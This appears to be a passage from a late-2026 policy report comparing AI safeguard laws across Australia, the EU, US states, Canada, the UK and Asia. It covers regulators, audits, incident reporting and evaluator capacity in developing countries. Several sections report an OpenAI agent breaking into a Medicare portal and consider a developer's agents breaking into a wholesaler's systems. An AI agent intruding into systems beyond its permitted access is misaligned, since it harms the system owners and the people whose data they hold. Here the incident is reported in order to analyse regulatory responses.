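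The lack of test cases is a serious problem for the government's plan to rely on existing law. Someone has to go to court to find out what that law requires, and victims often can't afford to or don't know that AI harmed them. Companies also get less certainty. The Commission is right that a new AI Act would be untested, but much of the existing law is also untested in cases where AI causes the harm.

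### From no regulator to a regulator

The Australian Government (2026) repeated in its March 2026 reply to the Senate committee that established laws would remain the foundation. It gave the AI Safety Institute A$29.8 million over four years to test frontier models and advise regulators, but stated that the institute "will not be a regulator". The institute therefore couldn't order developers to do anything, though it could tell ministers that no law protected the wholesaler.

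The government changed direction in July, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, an Office of AI in his department to draft them, and legislation for early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. He warned against handing control of Australia's security to "foreign monopolies". Ministers also set out priorities for existing areas of law, which the Attorney-General's Department published. They include a duty on AI companies to build in safety, further privacy reform, and possible consumer rules on shops that set prices by watching their customers.

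On 10 November, two months after the government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare portal, Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Jacqueline So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six obligations for AI companies:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
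- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards and technology change

The regulator could impose heavy penalties on companies that don't comply. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator remains a plan until parliament passes the legislation, though some reports describe it as already established.

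These obligations would help in the wholesaler's case. The developer would have to look for the risk that its agents break into other people's systems, let an assessor test for it, and report a break-in. A regulator would be responsible for making sure it did. The wholesaler might still struggle to get compensation, because nothing announced so far makes it easier to prove who was at fault.

The rejected job applicant would gain less than under the 2024 proposal. None of the six obligations requires a company to tell people that AI helped decide their case, or to let them contest the result. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the measures as duties for frontier developers, so they may not apply to the retailer or its software vendor. Privacy or consumer reform could fill that gap later, but the government has prioritized dangers from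 the most powerful models.

The institute also has to find people who can do the work. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked how the government would know that its testers were capable. The society's members would benefit from formal requirements for such jobs, but the question is reasonable because the institute has an average of about A$7.5 million a year to test models that cost far more to build.

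### The United States, Britain and Canada

In an earlier, broad US review, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, asked the public in 2023 how to hold AI developers accountable. It received more than 1,400 comments and published its AI Accountability Policy Report in March 2024. NTIA saw accountability as a chain in which developers disclose information, independent evaluators check it, and bad results have consequences. Its eight recommendations included guidelines for AI auditors, standard disclosures similar to nutrition labels, work on how liability law applies to AI, and compulsory independent evaluation of some high-risk systems. It also wanted national registries of high-risk systems, audits and incidents.

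NTIA couldn't make any of this compulsory. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a general law that requires independent audits. The idea of setting rules for the government's own AI survived, and it didn't need a new law from Congress. Federal agencies still have to list their AI uses and manage the risks of high-impact ones.

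The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. It was most concerned about harms for which no person would be legally responsible. Many crimes and civil claims depend on what somebody knew or intended, and AI can act in ways that neither its developer nor its user foresaw. The Commission raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, as companies have, so that a victim could sue the system itself. However, a victim would gain little from suing a system that had no money or insurance. The paper proposed no reforms, but the Commission has since taken on a review of product liability law, whose main statute dates from 1987.

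The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful AI models. By December 2025, the only bill the Productivity Commission could point to was one that a member of the House of Lords had introduced independently, and it hadn't reached a second reading.

Canada got further, but its bill never passed. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger package. Amendments would have required developers to share model cards, short documents describing a model's intended use, data and performance. The package lapsed in early 2025 when parliament was prorogued before an election. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister that May, soon signalled that he would put less emphasis on regulation. By the end of the year, the Productivity Commission had found no indication of whether the bill would return.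 Without it, Canada's rules on automated decisions still don't apply to private companies.

### Evidence or an incident?

The Medicare breach only partly explains Australia's November measures, which White describes as the government's response to it. Albanese had promised AI legislation in July, and the government didn't hear about the breach until September. None of the reviews explains the July decision well either, because the Productivity Commission had advised against broad AI rules and the Stress Test was almost a year old. Albanese's own reasons were mostly sovereignty, jobs and public confidence. Incidents elsewhere may also have contributed. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that a string of hacking cases had increased global unease about AI.

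The breach probably did more to shape the legislation's contents. The 2024 proposal would have made deployers report serious failures to developers, whereas the new plan makes AI companies report cybersecurity incidents to the government, which OpenAI was slow to do. Most of the other obligations resemble earlier proposals. The 2024 guardrails already included security, risk management and outside scrutiny, and Good Ancestors had asked for published safety frameworks. The reviews may therefore have had a delayed effect, by giving officials proposals to use once ministers wanted to act.

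Narrower reviews have had mixed results. Treasury found in 2025 that consumer law might need a clearer definition of "manufacturer", and the government promised to make such changes "when appropriate". A 2022 review of the Privacy Act led to the new rule on automated decisions in privacy policies. It also proposed a right for individuals to ask how such decisions are made, which would help a rejected applicant much more, but the government was still considering that proposal in March.

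A scandal doesn't always lead to a new law either. In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government. The government accepted that recommendation, but in March 2026 officials were still developing the framework.

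## How do countries' safeguards compare?

At the end of 2026, Australia has promised a regulator but has few binding AI rules for companies. Other governments have made different choices about whom to regulate and when to start. The table compares twelve jurisdictions as of December 2026. "In force" means that a rule binds somebody now, and "adopted" means that the rule has passed but the duty hasn't started. "Voluntary" means that a government encourages the safeguard through guidance or a programme but doesn't require it, and "proposed" means that ministers or lawmakers have put it forward.

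The table covers rules written for AI or automated decisions, including those in data protection law. It leaves out ordinary rights, such as the right to appeal against a refused benefit, and rules for single products such as cars. The last column covers penalties for breaking the rules in the other columns.

| | Impact assessment | Independent audit or evaluation | Incident reports to government | Public disclosure | Redress | Regulator with penalties |
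|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In force for risky uses of personal data; adopted for some high-risk systems | Adopted for some biometrics and products; voluntary code for frontier models | In force for the most capable models; adopted for high-risk systems | In force for chatbots and deepfakes; adopted for the high-risk database | In force for solely automated decisions; adopted for high-risk systems | In force |
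| UK | In force for risky uses of personal data | Voluntary | Absent | In force for central government | In force for solely automated decisions | In force for personal data only |
| US federal | In force for agencies' high-impact uses | Voluntary; proposed in a Senate bill | Absent | In force for agencies | In force for agencies' high-impact uses | Absent |
| California | In force for privacy risks and frontier models | Voluntary | In force for frontier models | In force for frontier models | Adopted for automated decisions | In force |
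| New York | Adopted for frontier models | In force for hiring tools in New York City | Adopted for frontier models | Adopted for frontier models; in force for the city's hiring tools | Absent | Adopted for frontier models; in force for the city's hiring tools |
| Canada (federal) | In force for departments | In force for departments, as expert review of riskier systems | Absent | In force for departments | In force for departments | In force for departments only |
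| Australia | In force, in stages, for federal agencies | Proposed for AI companies | Proposed | In force for federal agencies; adopted for privacy policies | Absent | Proposed |
| South Korea | In force, but only as a duty to make an effort | Voluntary | Absent | In force | In force for fully automated decisions | In force, but with a grace period for fines |
| Japan | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent | Absent |
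| China | In force for automated decisions about people | In force, as a review by the regulator before launch | In force for illegal content | In force | In force for solely automated decisions | In force |
| Singapore | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent | Absent |
| Brazil | Proposed; the data regulator can already demand one | In force only if a company withholds an explanation | Proposed | Proposed | In force for solely automated decisions | In force for personal data; proposed for AI |

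China is the only jurisdiction with a binding rule in every column, but the number of binding rules doesn't measure how well a country protects people. For example, China's regulator reviews chatbots before launch partly to stop them producing political content that the state forbids, which doesn't help someone whom a model has wrongly refused a loan.

Two safeguards with the same label in the table can also differ greatly in scope. Canada's federal rules on automated decisions apply to government departments but not to banks, although Quebec gives people some rights when a company makes a decision about them entirely by computer.

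A legal duty may also go unenforced. The table marks New York City's bias audit law as in force, although state auditors judged the city's enforcement ineffective.

International rankings have the same weakness. One criterion in the AI and Democratic Values Index, from the American research group Center for AI and Digital Policy, is whether a country has endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which a government can do quickly. Policies are easy to count because governments publish them. Hardly any government counts how many people got a wrong automated decision corrected, so nobody can rank countries by that.

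### The EU's new timetable

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Union changed the later stages with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
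| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes; the AI Office's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems that were on sale before August |
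| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring software |
| 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

In the regulation's preamble, the European Union explains that the technical standards and the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the Act were not ready on time. Starting on schedule would have made compliance more expensive than lawmakers thought justified.

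Both reasons concern preparations by governments and standards bodies, and both could recur. The European Commission had proposed that the duties start once the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan more easily for a fixed date, but they will face the same problem in 2027 if the standards are late again and lawmakers don't grant another delay.

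The preamble also describes an exemption for vendors that have lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline. They can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until they significantly change its design. The vendor of the retailer's hiring software could launch a version in November 2027 and sell it for years. The exemption suits lifts better than software, which vendors update all the time. It also gives vendors a reason not to redesign a flawed system.

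Some critics think the EU conceded too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates, that its requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only buy the EU time. The main requirements for high-risk systems do survive, but the omnibus does more than move dates. It narrows the definition of a safety component, moves machinery largely out of the Act and into the product law for machinery, and gives medium-sized companies some of the relief that small ones already had. It also replaces the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

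Critics on the other side worry about the people AI systems affect in the meantime. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities were concerned about postponing the core rules and asked lawmakers to consider keeping some duties, such as those on transparency, on the original schedule. This objection seems stronger for transparency duties than for accuracy requirements, which are hard to meet without standards. A retailer doesn't need a standard to tell an applicant that software scored her, but she now has to wait 16 months longer for the right to be told.

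Lawmakers did reject one relaxation. A provider can decide that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring such providers to register their systems in the EU database, but according to the law firm Cooley, parliament and the member states kept the requirement, with a simpler form. This was a good decision, given how leniently Dutch government bodies rated their own systems, because a public entry at least lets someone dispute the provider's opinion.

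The omnibus also strengthens enforcement against the largest AI companies. If a company makes both a general-purpose model and the product built on it, the AI Office in Brussels will generally supervise the product, although national authorities will still supervise areas such as policing and finance. When the Office finds that a company it supervises has broken the rules, it must publish the company's name and any penalty.

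### The American states

The United States has no general federal law on AI safeguards, so states have written their own. Some of these laws cover frontier developers, and others cover automated decisions about individuals.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Start | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Publish a safety framework; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
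| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Similar, with a new state office that can write detailed rules | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same | Similar, plus a yearly outside audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | Attorney general |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers and users of tools that materially influence important decisions | Notice, explanation, correction of data, human review | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Attorney general; where a fault can be fixed, 60 days to fix it, until 2030 |
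| California, privacy rules on automated decisions | Larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data | Notice, a right to opt out, explanation | 1 January 2027 | Privacy agency and attorney general |

California and New York count a frontier developer as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's legislators cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. A repeat violation in New York now carries a penalty of up to $3 million, which is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest of these large developers. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the American penalties are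 still small for companies of this size.

Illinois went furthest. Large developers will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). However, each developer writes its own safety framework, so a company could pass its audit by complying with a vague framework that promises very little.

A California law signed in September, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria for designating qualified AI auditors and procedures for suspending or removing bad ones by January 2028. Designated auditors may charge the company they assess a market-rate fee, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. No company has to hire one, but the law offers a modest incentive, because a court hearing a claim about harm from AI can consider an audit that meets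 the scheme's standards. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state register of AI auditors.

Illinois will require an audit, and California will check the auditors' competence. A developer could presumably hire a California-designated auditor for its Illinois audit, if the auditor also meets Illinois's conditions. If most developers did that, each law would make up for much of what the other lacks.

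Frontier developers sell the same models everywhere, so these laws matter beyond the states that passed them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three frontier laws as a de facto national standard. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois. A developer that avoided these states would lose a large share of its customers.

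### What happened to Colorado's law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and, in many cases, to assess the impact of their systems. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and in April a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement. On 1 May legislators introduced a replacement, which the governor signed 13 days later, and the original law never took effect.

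Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the state's new law, which covers tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. If a retailer in Colorado scores an applicant with such software and rejects her, it has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. She can ask for the personal data the software used, correct mistakes in it, and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. Vendors must tell employers about the software's known limitations.

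These are better individual rights than an applicant has in most places, and they should catch a mistake such as somebody else's employment record in her file. They are much less likely to catch discrimination. The old law required steps to prevent it, while the new one focuses on notice and rights for individuals (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). An applicant whom the software marks down for a speech impediment will see only her own case, so she can't tell whether it treats hundreds of others the same way, and the new law doesn't require anyone to check. Anyone who does find a pattern can still sue under ordinary discrimination law, and the new act explains how courts should divide the fault between vendor and employer.

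California's rules start on the same day, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different" in *A view from DC*. California covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter actually weighs the score against the rest of the application, the retailer may fall outside California's rules but still have to follow Colorado's.

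Business and privacy groups both object to the draft rules that Colorado's attorney general has written to fill in the details. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding. The objection is fair, since the final rules may appear only shortly before companies have to follow them. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations want stronger rules.

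### Washington against the states

The federal government has spent much of the past year trying to limit state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's criticism of "50 discordant" state standards. A president can't repeal a state law, though courts can strike one down and Congress can override it. New York and Illinois both went ahead with their laws.

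Congress has bills to consider but has passed none of them. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one that would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not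 precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The critics have good reasons for concern. If even METR doubted that it could detect a higher risk at Anthropic, a government would struggle to prove an imminent catastrophe in court. And if the final wording overrode state duties to hire an auditor, Illinois's audit requirement could end before the first audit takes place. However, a single federal law would save companies from writing several versions of the same report and protect people in states that have no AI law. Whether these benefits outweigh the critics' concerns depends on how strong the federal duties are.

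In November Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. An AI company does have an interest in rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Lawmakers can limit this advantage by exempting small developers from the expensive duties, as California does.

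### Three approaches

The EU, South Korea and the supporters of Brazil's bill favour a broad law that covers many uses of AI, and enforcement of such laws tends to come late. South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" systems in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Their operators must manage risks, keep people in charge and explain results where possible, but they only have to try to assess the effect on people's rights. The highest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 with stricter duties for high-risk systems and fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million).

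A broad law would help the rejected job applicant most, because it covers ordinary software as well as frontier models. The delay before it takes effect gives standards bodies time to write standards and companies time to prepare. Opponents can also use the delay to change the law, as they did in Colorado.

Japan, Singapore and the UK rely mainly on existing law and add guidance. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but not fine them. Singapore offers AI Verify, a set of tools companies can use to test their own systems. Guidance can keep up with the technology better than legislation can. Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026, while the EU is still waiting for standards that the Commission requested in 2023. But companies can ignore guidance, and existing law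 is often untested on AI. Australia relied on this approach in late 2025 but decided against it within a year.

California, New York and Illinois have put their AI safety duties on frontier developers, and Australia plans to do something similar. A regulator can get to know a handful of companies well, and these are the companies whose models could do the most damage. The duties also add little cost for the rest of the economy. But they don't help someone rejected by a simple scoring model. The $500 million revenue threshold also leaves a gap, since a young company could train a very capable model long before it earns that much.

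Several governments combine these approaches, and some don't fit any of them. The American and Canadian federal governments have set binding rules for their own agencies but not for most companies. China regulates public-facing AI services one type at a time and requires approval before launch.

Someone applying for a job at the retailer would therefore be best protected in Colorado from January, or in the EU from December 2027. A government in Australia's position after the Medicare breach would get more help from a law aimed at frontier developers, though the three American laws of this kind may not cover an incident that did so little harm.

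### Countries without evaluators

Most countries don't appear in the table, and many of them couldn't carry out the checks it lists. Dias examined this problem for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies. The research draws on interviews with 20 people who do assurance work in Africa, Latin America and East and Southeast Asia. They are well placed to describe the obstacles, but there are too few of them to show how common each one is.

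Lack of money is an obstacle. India initially set aside about $2 million for AI trust and safety and Brazil about $7 million, compared with $65 million for Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025, although India has about twenty times as many people as Britain. Testing AI systems can be expensive. Stanford University's HELM project, which tested 30 language models, paid $38,001 for access to the commercial ones and used about 19,500 hours of computing time on specialised chips for the others. About three quarters of the world's clusters of such chips are in the United States, and only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI. Evaluators elsewhere can rent chips over the internet, but the most powerful ones cost around $64,000 a month.

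People with both technical and legal skills are also scarce. Few universities in poorer countries teach this combination, and many who learn it leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Certification bodies often lack the staff to audit organizations against ISO/IEC 42001.

Even a well-funded evaluator can't simply reuse foreign tests. A widely used test of bias in language models covers age, disability, sex, race, religion and several other characteristics, but not caste. Hiring software that marks down surnames common among lower castes could therefore get excellent results on that test and still unfairly reject thousands of Indian applicants. Before Indian researchers could use an adapted version to test a model, they had to check the questions by hand, add and remove some, have people confirm that the rest made sense in India, translate them into seven languages, check the translations and devise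 new measures. Those seven are a small share of the more than 120 languages spoken in India.

Privacy laws can also raise costs. A research organisation in Kenya had to use expensive methods that keep data on local devices, because national laws restrict moving it across borders. Dias thinks anonymising the data would have protected people equally well for a fraction of the cost. That may be too optimistic, since people can sometimes be identified from anonymised records.

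These countries also have little influence over the rules. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body counted seven important international efforts on AI governance outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. Kenya is the only developing country in the international network of AI safety institutes.

One of Dias's interviewees said that the companies in developing countries that do pay for assurance mostly have foreign clients, and pay for it because of foreign laws such as the EU's AI Act. If that is typical, the EU's delay has also postponed some demand for evaluators in Nairobi or São Paulo.

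A government could create demand at home by passing its own law, but it might face retaliation. The EU's AI Act provoked threats of tariffs, even though the EU is one of the largest markets in the world. Dias expects that smaller countries would face similar pressure if they required foreign developers to hand over documents or undergo assessments, and that most couldn't withstand it, especially those that depend on aid. We can't tell from the interviews how often fear of such pressure has stopped a law. Many of these governments also have more urgent problems, such as hunger or war, and some believe that assurance would slow AI adoption.

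Anyone can download an open-weight model, so local evaluators can test it without the developer's permission and without paying for each question. They still need chips and a test in the right language, and if they find a fault, they may have no way to make a foreign developer fix it.
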